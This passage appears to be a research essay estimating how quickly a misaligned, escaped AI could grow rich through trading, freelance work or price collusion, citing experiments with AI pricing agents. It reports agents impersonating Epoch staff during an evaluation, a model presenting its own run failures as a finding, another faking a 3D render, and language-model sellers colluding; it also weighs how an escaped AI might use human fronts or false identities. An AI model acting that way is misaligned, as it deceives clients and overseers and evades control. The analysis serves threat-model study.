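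In a sample from April and May 2026, 366 of 624 price gaps lasted more than 50 minutes. Most of the others closed within seconds or minutes, with a median of about 16 seconds. Traders could cash in nearly all the gaps in the sample only after the event was over. A trader who pays 98 cents for a set that pays $1 in a year's time earns about 2%, which might be less than a savings account would earn. Gaps that traders could cash in immediately with the conversion tool were much rarer. So a visible price gap that stays open may not be a real profit opportunity.

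In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) recorded prices during 173 basketball games and found only seven usable price gaps within a single market, with a median length of 3.6 seconds. Their system checked prices every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so it would have missed most shorter gaps. Some of the seven may not have been real, since Gebele and colleagues traced similar gaps to glitches in Polymarket's data feed.

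Cheng and colleagues found more price gaps between related markets. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a bet on the two-point margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. They found 290 usable gaps of this type, which lasted a median of 16 seconds and offered a median return of about 1%. In about three-quarters of them, a trader could buy only about 15 contracts of each kind on average, for a profit of roughly 15 cents.

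An agent might grow $100 quickly for a while on trades like these, but it could not do the same with $1 million because the trades could not absorb that much money.

### What faster decay would cost the discoverer

If an edge fades at a steady percentage rate, it has a half-life, which is the time its profit takes to fall by half. In May 2026, Meng and Chen, in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, proposed a formula for this. ("Alpha" is the finance industry's word for a return above the market's.)

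h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the monthly rate at which the edge would fade anyway, and δ is the extra decay caused by AI traders, defined as Nφρa/λ. N is the number of investment firms, φ is the share of them using AI, ρ is how similar their AI systems are on a scale from 0 to 1, a is how heavily they trade, and λ is how far each trade moves the price.

With no AI traders and a θ of 0.012, a trading edge has a half-life of 58 months. Meng and Chen estimate that the half-life is now 18 months, assuming that 70% of firms use AI and that ρ is 0.6. An 18-month half-life implies a δ of about 0.0265. If δ doubled, the half-life would fall to about 11 months.

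Suppose an edge earns $1 million a month at first and then decays exponentially. In total it earns $1 million divided by the monthly decay rate, or $1 million × h / ln 2, where h is the half-life in months. The table includes a five-month half-life because the typical profit on Polymarket conversions fell at roughly that rate.

| Half-life | Profit in the first year | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
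| 58 months | $11.2 million | $84 million |
| 18 months | $9.6 million | $26 million |
| 5 months | $5.8 million | $7.2 million |

Cutting the half-life from 58 months to 18 removes more than two-thirds of the total profit but only 14% of the first year's. Decay at these rates mainly removes income that would have arrived years later. To stop a misaligned AI from growing rich quickly from a large edge, competitors would have to close that edge within weeks. With a half-life of one week, the same edge would earn about $330,000 in total.

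An agent could also replace its old edges with new ones. If it found one edge like this every month, its income would eventually settle at about $84 million a month with a 58-month half-life, and still at about $26 million a month with an 18-month one. How rich it became would then depend on whether it could keep finding edges that its peers missed.

Meng and Chen took the 18-month figure from their estimate of how quickly recent edges have faded and worked backwards from it to δ, so it is an input to the model rather than a finding. The empirical part of their paper uses calibrated simulations, which are artificial data built to resemble real fund holdings and returns. In these simulations, investment firms' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. This shows that the theory can reproduce such a pattern, but it is not independent evidence that AI caused one. Meng and Chen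 say they have not established that AI adoption makes edges fade faster.

Their starting half-life of 58 months, based on McLean and Pontiff's data, may be too short. If a predictor's return were 0.582% a month at publication and halved every 58 months, it would average 0.263% a month over the next 156 months, almost exactly what McLean and Pontiff measured. But part of the 0.582% was probably coincidence. If the return instead started at the 0.402% a month that predictors earned just before publication, a half-life of about ten years would produce the same average.

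The formula also gives similarity too large a role. If ρ is zero, δ is zero too, so AI traders would not speed up the decay no matter how many there were. But in Meng and Chen's equations, ρ describes how far the systems share errors. A thousand agents that notice the same underpriced share will all buy it, even if their errors are unrelated, and their buying will close the gap between its price and its value. The formula also makes δ smaller when each trade moves the price further, which is odd because a given amount of buying should then close the gap sooner.

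The idea of crowding, in which similar systems make the same trades, has better support than the formula. McLean and Pontiff found that after a predictor was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same funds traded on all the published ones. Crowded traders can also lose money at the same time. Meng and Chen cite August 2007, when many funds using similar mathematical strategies sold at once and suffered extreme losses.

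Meng and Chen expect AI systems to crowd into the same trades because they learn from much the same data, because firms feel safer using proven methods, and because AI makes copying fast. If a misaligned AI were one of many copies of a popular model, the other copies would probably find the same edges at about the same time. It would have a better chance where others lack the data, and Meng and Chen accept that edges may survive in private markets and emerging economies.

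### Who pays for trading profits

A trader can earn more than the market return only if someone else earns less. In Kyle's model, the profit comes from noise traders. In a prediction market, the buyers' own money funds the payouts, so traders' gains and losses sum to zero, leaving aside fees and interest.

Kalshi, a large American prediction market, advertises that it has no "house" and that its customers bet against one another. Davis-Diver (2026) writes in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* that most of its market makers are sophisticated trading institutions. They include a Kalshi affiliate, as well as outside trading firms and hedge funds that receive special perks for quoting prices. Brad Lipton and Toyosi Odusola found in the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) that ordinary users have lost about $500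 million and that professionals have taken most of the profits.

That $500 million is a rough guide to how much a new trading agent could win there. The agent would have to take money from ordinary users, in competition with firms that already do so, or beat those firms. The whole $500 million is very roughly a millionth of the world's wealth, so even an agent that won all of it would still have to double its wealth about twenty times, relative to everyone else's, to match the rest of the world.

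Ordinary users might also stop losing money. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, the noise traders' net orders typically came to 1,000 shares, and an insider made $1,000 in a single round. If enough noise traders left to reduce that to 500 shares, market makers would move the price twice as far for each share ordered, and the insider would make only $500. If all of them left, only traders who knew more than the market makers would remain. The market makers would lose on every trade, so they would stop quoting prices.

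People who use AI agents could have much the same effect without leaving. If someone asks a competent agent to bet on tonight's basketball game, it might refuse to pay more than a fair price, or point out that the other side is probably a hedge fund. The user would then lose less, so the hedge fund would earn less. But agents could also make betting so easy that people bet more, and people who bet for fun may ignore good advice. Others, such as farmers insuring against a bad harvest, have good reasons to accept a small expected loss. So the supply of losing trades would probably shrink rather than disappear.

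The spread of capable agents could therefore reduce trading profits by adding rivals who compete for the same edge and by reducing the number of poorly informed people whose losses fund those profits. A misaligned AI with information nobody else had could avoid the rivals, but it would still need someone to trade against.

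## What happens to freelance earnings when many agents can do the work?

When an AI agent sells useful work, the client who pays $100 for a good translation is better off too, whereas a trader with an edge needs someone on the other side to lose money. Freelancing also takes very little money to start, so it may suit a misaligned AI with few resources better than trading does.

Suppose clients pay people $100 for a job that an AI agent can do with $2 of computing. The first agent to offer this keeps about $98 a job, almost fifty times what it spends. At that stage, only the number of clients limits its income. With ten jobs a day, it makes about $358,000 a year.

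When equally good agents arrive, they undercut one another, as the two translators did, until the price barely covers computing and overheads such as payment fees and advertising. If overheads are 30 cents a job, the price settles at about $2.30.

The sellers with the lowest costs set the price. Suppose they are companies that pay $2 per job for wholesale computing, and competition pushes the price down to $2. An agent that rents the same computing at a retail price of $3 then loses $1 on every job. Much smaller differences matter too. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models and pay a 5.5% fee on the credit they buy. On $2 of computing the fee is 11 cents, enough to turn a break-even job into a loss.

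Even a small margin matters, though, because a freelancer can reuse its money every day. An agent that made 5% a day on its spending would double its money every two weeks. Twenty doublings, which would multiply its money about a million times, would take a little over nine months. But its supply of work would have to grow as fast as its money. With $1 million to spend, it would need more than 400,000 jobs a day that cost it $2.30 each. A shortage of clients would probably stop it long before it was very rich, even if competition left it a small margin.

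### What replaceable work pays

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the same idea for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power that goes into the task, and α is the computing power needed to match one unit of human work. Because the formula simply adds the two together, a unit of human work is worth exactly as much as α units of computing. In a competitive market, where workers and chips earn what they add to output, that unit of work pays

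W = A × α

where A is what one more unit of computing would add to the economy's output.

Suppose translating a contract takes four hours on a chip, and an hour on the chip is worth 50 cents in other uses. The translation then pays $2, whether a person or an AI does it. If chips became scarce and the value of an hour rose to $5, the same translation would pay $20. So the lowest price for the work is what the chip time is worth in other uses, which can be far more than the cost of the electricity.

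A person who translates the contract saves the economy four hours of chip time, and the $2 is the value of that saving. An AI agent uses those four hours and owes the chip's owner $2. In Restrepo's model, an agent that rents its computing therefore earns nothing from its work, whatever computing costs. An agent that owned the chip would keep the $2, but it could earn as much by renting the chip out.

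People can also switch to whichever of their tasks would take the most computing to replicate. If the translator can repair boilers, and an AI would need 400 hours of chip time for one repair, each repair pays $200. This is partly why Restrepo can prove that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. Labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero, because the supply of computing grows without limit and the number of people does not.

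*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that people may keep some physical work for a very long time. Seeing, walking and handling objects come easily to humans but can take enormous amounts of computing to automate. Logic and mathematics take relatively little. Most freelance work done on a computer is closer to logic and mathematics in this respect, so its price can fall further than the price of physical work.

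Restrepo assumes competition, so his model cannot show that competition will happen. His main results also describe the long run. For the transition, he considers a case in which computing is plentiful and progress depends on finding better algorithms. Pay for a scarce skill can then stay high until AI masters the last task that needs it, and then drop at once to the cost of computing. The first AI agent to master such a task could charge the high price until other agents mastered it too.

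### The price of AI itself

Sellers of AI already compete in much this way. Demirer and colleagues studied data from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Between early and late 2025, the number of companies running AI models for customers rose from 27 to 90. Most of the newcomers offered open models, which any company with enough chips can download and run, and more than twenty companies sold access to some of the same models. Models as good as the best of 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper.

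The price of a given level of AI performance has kept falling, by a factor of 13 a year according to a September 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly by this measure. Better hardware explains only part of the fall, since Epoch AI (2026) also found that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Much of the rest probably comes from more efficient models and software. At a factor of 13 a year, a job that needs $2 of computing would need about 15 cents' worth a year later, and competitors would soon pass the saving on to clients.

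Buyers in the same market do not always choose the cheapest seller. Closed models, which only their developers and a few partners can run, cost about ten times as much as open models with similar test scores. Yet open models handle less than 30% of the tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for. The tests may miss differences that matter to customers. Customers may also stay with closed models out of habit or because switching takes money and effort. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still send more than 90% of their requests to one of them. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automation.

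Whoever controls a popular closed model can charge well above cost, at least for a while, though the most-used model on OpenRouter typically holds first place for only a few months. A freelance agent that rents the model pays this markup. It may not need such a model for simple work, since Demirer and colleagues found that people who use AI for translation mostly choose models well below the best. Programming relies on models close to the frontier, so an agent's minimum costs are higher there.

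### How many agents could compete

In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for chips' memory and how fast chips exchange data, both of which matter a great deal for running agents.

Li and Bye (2026) calculated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years, running today's best models day and night, could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a model that needs less compute, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once.

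There may not be enough work for all the agents. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But Li and Bye calculate that the new chips would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion at today's prices, even if only a fifth of the computing served paying customers. Prices would have to fall by roughly 60% to 80% for customers to buy all of that fifth for $1 trillion.

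A compute shortage is also possible. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that one is likely soon if recent trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents do, and that it would raise the price of the best models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Demand across the economy cannot grow that fast for long, but even a few months of such growth would outpace the supply of compute, which grows 4.6-fold a year. Freelance jobs would then cost more.

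### Which jobs agents can do

Prices fall towards the cost of computing only for jobs that many agents can do well enough to satisfy a client. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The 240 projects cost clients a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. That averages $600 and more than 25 hours per project. Human judges decide whether each agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

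In October 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the best result was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the best figure today is probably higher.

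These results also say something about costs. If clients pay only for work they accept, a seller has to recover the cost of its failures as well:

break-even price = cost of one attempt / share of attempts that clients accept

The test allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. If every attempt used the full budget, each accepted project would cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. The true costs are lower because most projects could finish without reaching the limit. Still, an agent that took on every project in mid-2026 might have struggled to make money even at the prices human freelancers charge. If computing costs fell by a factor of 13 within a year and nothing else changed, the $950 would drop to about $73.

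An agent could do much better by attempting only the projects it will succeed at, spending at most $150 on each and collecting $600 at the average price. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The Center improved their results by adding a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Until agents judge their own work better, those that can predict their failures have an advantage that has little to do with the quality of their work.

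Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they cannot yet do certain jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. Prices will therefore probably collapse for some kinds of freelance work and stay at human rates for others.

The index measures the quality of agents' work, and freelancers' earnings may have moved differently. Employment data offer only indirect evidence, since they may miss changes in what freelancers charge. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found that employment trends across occupations are correlated with how much people use AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they use it to assist workers. As of May 2026, seven of the lab's twelve indicators showed no evidence that AI was transforming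 the wider economy. These findings are consistent with agents competing seriously for only some kinds of work.

### Where better work still pays

Epoch AI has tested AI models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the required points. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

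The second round, in November 2026, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of test scores. So a model can do very well on public tests and still produce work that needs correcting. A client with a demanding job would have good reason to pay more for an agent that made fewer mistakes.

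Most of that premium probably goes to the model's developer. Anyone can rent Fable 5.2, so agents that use it compete until their work sells for little more than what Anthropic charges them. A misaligned AI would keep the premium only if it were better than every model its rivals could rent. Such premiums may also be limited to difficult work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

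Freelance earnings can disappear quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

Sellers can also earn more by being easier to trust. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of human verification rather than the cost of automation. Suppose an unknown agent charges $2.30 for a translation, and the client has to pay an expert $30 to check it. The translation then costs the client $32.30 in total. A seller whose work needs no checking could charge nearly that much and earn almost $30 more per job than the unknown agent, even if its translations were no better. Other trusted sellers would then compete for that extra $30.

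AI may eventually do the checking cheaply, but it's not yet good enough for complicated projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected the work, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of producing it from the 3D model the client wanted, and someone had to open the 3D file to notice.

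### Selling work without a legal identity

A misaligned AI that has escaped its owner would find it harder to earn clients' trust than its competitors would, because it cannot own a company in its own name, sign an enforceable contract or go to court. If an ordinary seller refuses a refund, a client who knows the seller's identity can sue. An AI with no legal identity can offer refunds too, but nobody can force it to pay them, so a careful client would trust its promises less. It may have to accept less than $2.30 for a job that a registered company sells for $20.

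If clients don't check work carefully, an AI willing to cheat could sell them work that only looks finished. This would bring in money for a while, but clients would then have a reason to avoid unknown sellers, including the same AI under a new name.

Without a good reputation, a new AI agent would struggle to win work at first. It might build a record by charging $1 for jobs that cost it $2.30, losing only $260 over 200 jobs. But thousands of other agents could afford to do the same, so clients would learn very little from such a record. They would learn more from a record of several years on expensive projects, which a newly escaped AI could not have. If it did earn a good reputation, it could profit more from it than a person could, because a human freelancer soon runs out of time for more work, whereas an AI agent can run a thousand copies under the same name. It would then have a lot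 to lose if a client caught one of them misbehaving.

Clients may also trust a model rather than an individual seller. Someone who wants work from Claude can buy it from Anthropic or an authorised partner. An escaped copy might do equally good work but would have trouble proving that it was Claude.

Identity checks are probably the biggest obstacle for an escaped AI. A freelance platform that requires a passport and a bank account shuts out an AI that has neither, but not an AI agent working openly for a registered firm. The escaped AI could pay a person to act as a front. If each job left a margin of $8 and the front took half, the AI would keep $4 while a lawful rival kept $8. The front could also keep all the money, since the AI could not easily report the theft.

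An agent could also use false identities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an October 2026 incident in which AI agents taking part in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data. The incident shows that agents sometimes attempt impersonation, but passing a platform's identity check and then collecting money for months would be considerably harder.

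An AI that got past a marketplace's identity checks would benefit from them, because they would keep out other agents with no legal identity. A marketplace without checks would be open to everyone else too, and prices there would probably be close to $2.30. So work is likely to pay least where an escaped AI can most easily sell it.

A misaligned AI selling its own work would also have trouble winning clients. A company that has spent months connecting one supplier's AI to its files and software has little reason to switch to an unknown seller's to save a few dollars. A misaligned AI still working inside such a product already has the clients, but its owner receives the income, as Grace pointed out. If it escapes, it can keep what it earns, but it loses those clients and has to start again as an unknown seller.

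## Do AI agents behave as rivals, or do they act together?

The price of a translation falls to $2.30 only if the agents selling it try to undercut one another, which is premise 4 of the argument. If they all went on charging $100, each would keep about $98 a job. To find out which happens, researchers have put AI agents in charge of competing firms in simulated markets, where the agents can usually communicate only through their prices.

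### How simple programs learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had learning programs set prices against one another over and over again. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every price a program could charge in every situation it might face. Here the situation is what each seller charged last time. After each period, the program updates the score of the price it chose:

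new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much later profit counts toward a price's score. A price cut that raises profit today can therefore still get a low score if the other seller tends to respond with low prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries another at random.

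The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it by charging less for a while, and then both gradually went back to high prices. The result held when Calvano and colleagues changed the number of sellers or gave them different costs.

Punishment works in the two-seller game because a seller loses more from it than it gains by cutting its price. Each seller pays $1 to make a unit. If they compete, both charge $1.47 and earn about $22 a period. If they cooperate perfectly, both charge $1.92 and earn about $34. A seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 earns about $41, a gain of $7. But if the other seller then charges the competitive price for even one period, the first earns at most $22 in that period, a loss of about $12 or more.

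Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a general condition for the case where undercutting ends the cooperation for good. A seller will refrain from it only if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

where D is its profit while undercutting, C its profit while cooperating and N its profit under competition. In this formula, δ is how much the seller values a dollar earned in the next period compared with a dollar now. With the figures above, the seller has to value it at 39 cents or more. With four sellers in the same game, the minimum rises to 56 cents, because an undercutter can take customers from three rivals instead of one. If a thousand agents leave the computer-part prices at $10 and $12, each makes $1 a day, and one that breaks ranks could take nearly the whole $1,000 for a day. It would have to value tomorrow's dollar at 99.9 cents.

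This seems to support premise 4, since a thousand agents need so much patience to cooperate. But the patience they need depends heavily on how quickly the other agents match a price cut. If they matched it within a minute rather than a day, the agent that cut its price would make about 70 cents extra and then lose its dollar a day. AI agents can watch prices constantly, so they may gain less from undercutting than human sellers do.

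Q-learning itself is probably too slow to matter much in practice. Keppo and colleagues trained similar programs until their choices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, or more than 270 years at one price a day. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this line of work, concludes that Q-learning takes too long to find collusive strategies to be relevant to a firm's goals. It also points out that the competitors in these experiments are committed to using the same algorithm.

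### What language models do as sellers

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same pricing game for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and showed it recent prices and its own earlier notes. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or punishment, or that the competitor was a computer program.

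Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Agents given the first set, which repeatedly told them not to undermine their profits, earned close to the $34 that full cooperation would bring. Agents given the second set, which mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, still earned about $28.60, roughly halfway between competition and full cooperation. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. It earned $27.19 on average, so greater ability reduced the collusion but did not end it.

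The researchers also looked for the cause by inserting a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

In this game, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Ordinary learning algorithms mostly ended up near the competitive price. Language models that saw every past price and chose a new one each period kept prices high. When the same kind of agent saw only a summary of the past and set a range of prices for 25 or 50 periods at a time, competition with its own copies drove the price down. How a firm sets up its agent can therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

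Agents can also keep prices up by producing less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 agents choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs with two firms, output sometimes fell to half the competitive level. Average prices were between 10% and more than 80% above the competitive price, and profits were usually higher too.

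The agents were able to compete. GPT-4 settled at the competitive output when it faced a program that always made the most profitable response to the market's last output. It produced less than that only against copies of itself, while still investing close to the best amount. Deshpande and Jacobson take this as evidence of deliberate cooperation, though two agents could also produce too little because they misjudge the market in the same way.

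A third possibility is that agents divide the market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models running competing firms came to specialise in different products without communicating. Each firm then faced less competition for its own product.

### Who collects the extra profit

Collusion would make one misaligned AI richer than its peers only if it got more than an equal share, as one seller does in some experiments. Deshpande and Jacobson found prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level in a market with five GPT-4 firms of different sizes. The four larger firms produced less than they would have under competition. The smallest, which started with 5% of the market, produced more, and its profit rose to over twice the competitive level.

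Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found a similar pattern among different companies' models. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, each using a cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. Lee tested eleven combinations of models 20 times each. Profit from perfect cooperation is about 2.5 times competitive profit, and the table gives the average share of the difference that sellers captured.

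| Models running the four sellers | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers did badly because they never settled on a price and usually charged too much, which drove customers away. In markets shared by two models, Gemini opened at the highest price and stayed highest, while its partners charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. DeepSeek consistently earned the most in these markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

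Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time. A seller whose rivals respond so rarely could keep undercutting them. In the two-seller game, if one seller charged $1.66 while its rival kept its price at $1.92, the first would earn about $41 a period and the rival only $20.

A misaligned AI might gain most when the other agents cooperate and it doesn't. By limiting their output, the others would keep prices high and let it earn extra profit that its ability alone would not. But this works best for a small seller. As the AI takes more of the market, the others lose more by ignoring it, and its extra output pushes the price down.

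### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Sellers can keep prices high because they fear punishment for cutting them, or simply from habit. A misaligned AI would do much better against sellers acting from habit. To tell which explanation was right, Tran and Yu copied a market partway through a run. They forced a seller in one copy to cut its price for a single period, then compared the other seller's behaviour in the two copies.

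The Q-learning programs punished a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money. Of nine language models that Tran and Yu had not trained for the game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. GPT-5.2 fully matched price cuts, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

Tran and Yu then trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The result depended on the rival it trained against:

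- Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its costs, which kept prices near the competitive level.
- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish a cut.
- Against a rival that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts.

When each competed against a copy of itself, the second and third versions earned about the same profit, close to that of a perfect cartel, so a developer who looked only at profits would see no difference between them. But an undercutter could exploit the second version indefinitely. The third version deterred large price cuts in four of nine training runs, though cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

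These models were tiny, and larger ones may learn to punish more readily, but several of the cartel-like results above probably depend on agents that would let a rival undercut them. This weakens the idea that AI agents are naturally good at colluding, but it also means competition might not stop a misaligned agent from exploiting the others.

### Trading algorithms

In financial markets, collusion means trading less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that have the same private information about an asset and learn by trial and error how heavily to trade on it. Without any agreement or communication, the traders learned to under-react to this information. Their orders moved the price less, so they earned more on each share, and their total profits were higher than competition would allow.

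Tran and Yu calculated how much traders can gain by cooperating in Kyle's model if market makers don't adjust. Two traders who each trade about a quarter less than they would under competition earn an eighth more. By the same arithmetic, ten traders who cooperated perfectly would triple their profits, but each would also have more to gain by cheating.

Dou and colleagues identify more than one way this can happen. The traders can learn price-trigger strategies, in which a suspicious price movement sets off heavier trading as a punishment. They can also learn badly. Random trades by others sometimes make a large order lose money, and a program that stops placing large orders after a few such losses never learns that they are profitable on average.

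When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment, they found mainly the second effect. The Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, but when one was forced to trade more heavily, the other did not react, and the first earned more. The effect disappeared when the programs could also learn from what other orders would have earned.

A capable AI would probably not make this mistake for long. GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned on, traded at almost exactly the competitive level in the same market. So far, the case for premise 4 looks stronger in trading than in pricing.

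### When the cooperation breaks down

Keppo and colleagues tested what weakens collusion in the pricing game, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Two patient copies charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one of them optimized only for immediate profit, the gap fell to 10%. When one had no access to the other's past prices, it fell to 7%. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled at a high price. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made almost no difference to the price, though the two took more than twice as long to settle.

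Patience may matter most here, because a misaligned AI with goals far in the future would be a patient seller. It would be willing to cooperate, but cooperation would work only if the other agents were patient too.

They also added more sellers. The last two columns below come from the game's demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price charged | Competitive price | Price with perfect cooperation |
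|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 |

With five sellers, the agents in Keppo and colleagues' study charged $1.51, about 15% more than the $1.31 or so that five competing sellers would charge. Keppo and colleagues report a gap of only 3% because they compared every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The $1.51 is an average of the lowest prices at the end of 1,000 periods, when the agents had still not settled on a stable price. The trend supports the claim that more rivals make collusion harder, but it doesn't show that five are enough to end it.

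Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged $2.31, and the price fell to about $2.00 when one was impatient. Keppo and colleagues count this fall as weaker collusion, but that reading also needs care because $2.31 is above the most profitable price. At $2.31, two sellers would earn about $24 each, hardly more than under competition, while at $2.00 they would earn about $33 each.

Mixing different models doesn't always prevent collusion. In Lee's experiments, collusion nearly vanished with one seller from each company, but Gemini and Claude together did better than either did alone. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as matching pairs.

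Instructions not to collude have given mixed results. They lowered GPT-5-mini's price to about $1.04 in the test by Keppo and colleagues, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that outside enforcement reduced collusion while a prohibition in the prompt did not. A misaligned AI might ignore such instructions anyway. In Deshpande and Jacobson's five-firm market, replacing just the two largest firms with programs that always made the most profitable reply brought prices almost back to the competitive level, even though the other three firms still used GPT-4.

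Lee also cites some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose if both adopted pricing software, but not if only one did. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents, and local petrol markets have very few sellers.

All these markets had a fixed number of sellers, which seriously limits what we can learn from them about how rich one agent could become. If new sellers could enter freely, a thousand agents that kept the $2 gap in the price of computer parts would soon have to share the $1,000 a day with thousands of newcomers. Collusion could then keep prices high for years without making any single agent rich, unless the group could also keep new sellers out.

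### Copies of one model

The thousand agents might also be copies of one model. If that model is misaligned and every copy wants the same outcome, such as more paperclips in the world, it doesn't matter to any of them which copy earns the money. They would have no reason to undercut each other and wouldn't need threats or trust to cooperate, so for the purposes of the argument they would be one competitor.

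Acting together could make a large difference in trading. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, two rivals who rushed to trade made only about $94 between them. Two copies with a shared goal could take turns, trade as patiently as a single insider, and make nearly $2,000 in total. An outside trader with the same information would prevent this, so premise 1 requires the many agents to have different goals.

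A group of copies would also start with many more resources than a single agent. If the copies together held a hundredth of what everyone else has, they would need fewer than seven doublings to catch up, while an agent with a millionth would need about twenty. This advantage helps only if the copies, rather than their owners, keep what they earn.

Copies of the same model may not share a goal that would lead them to cooperate. Companies adapt the same model to different jobs with further training, which may change what it pursues. Even if two copies have goals that can be described in the same words, such as "get money for myself" or "survive", each wants the outcome for itself, so they may compete as hard as unrelated models would.

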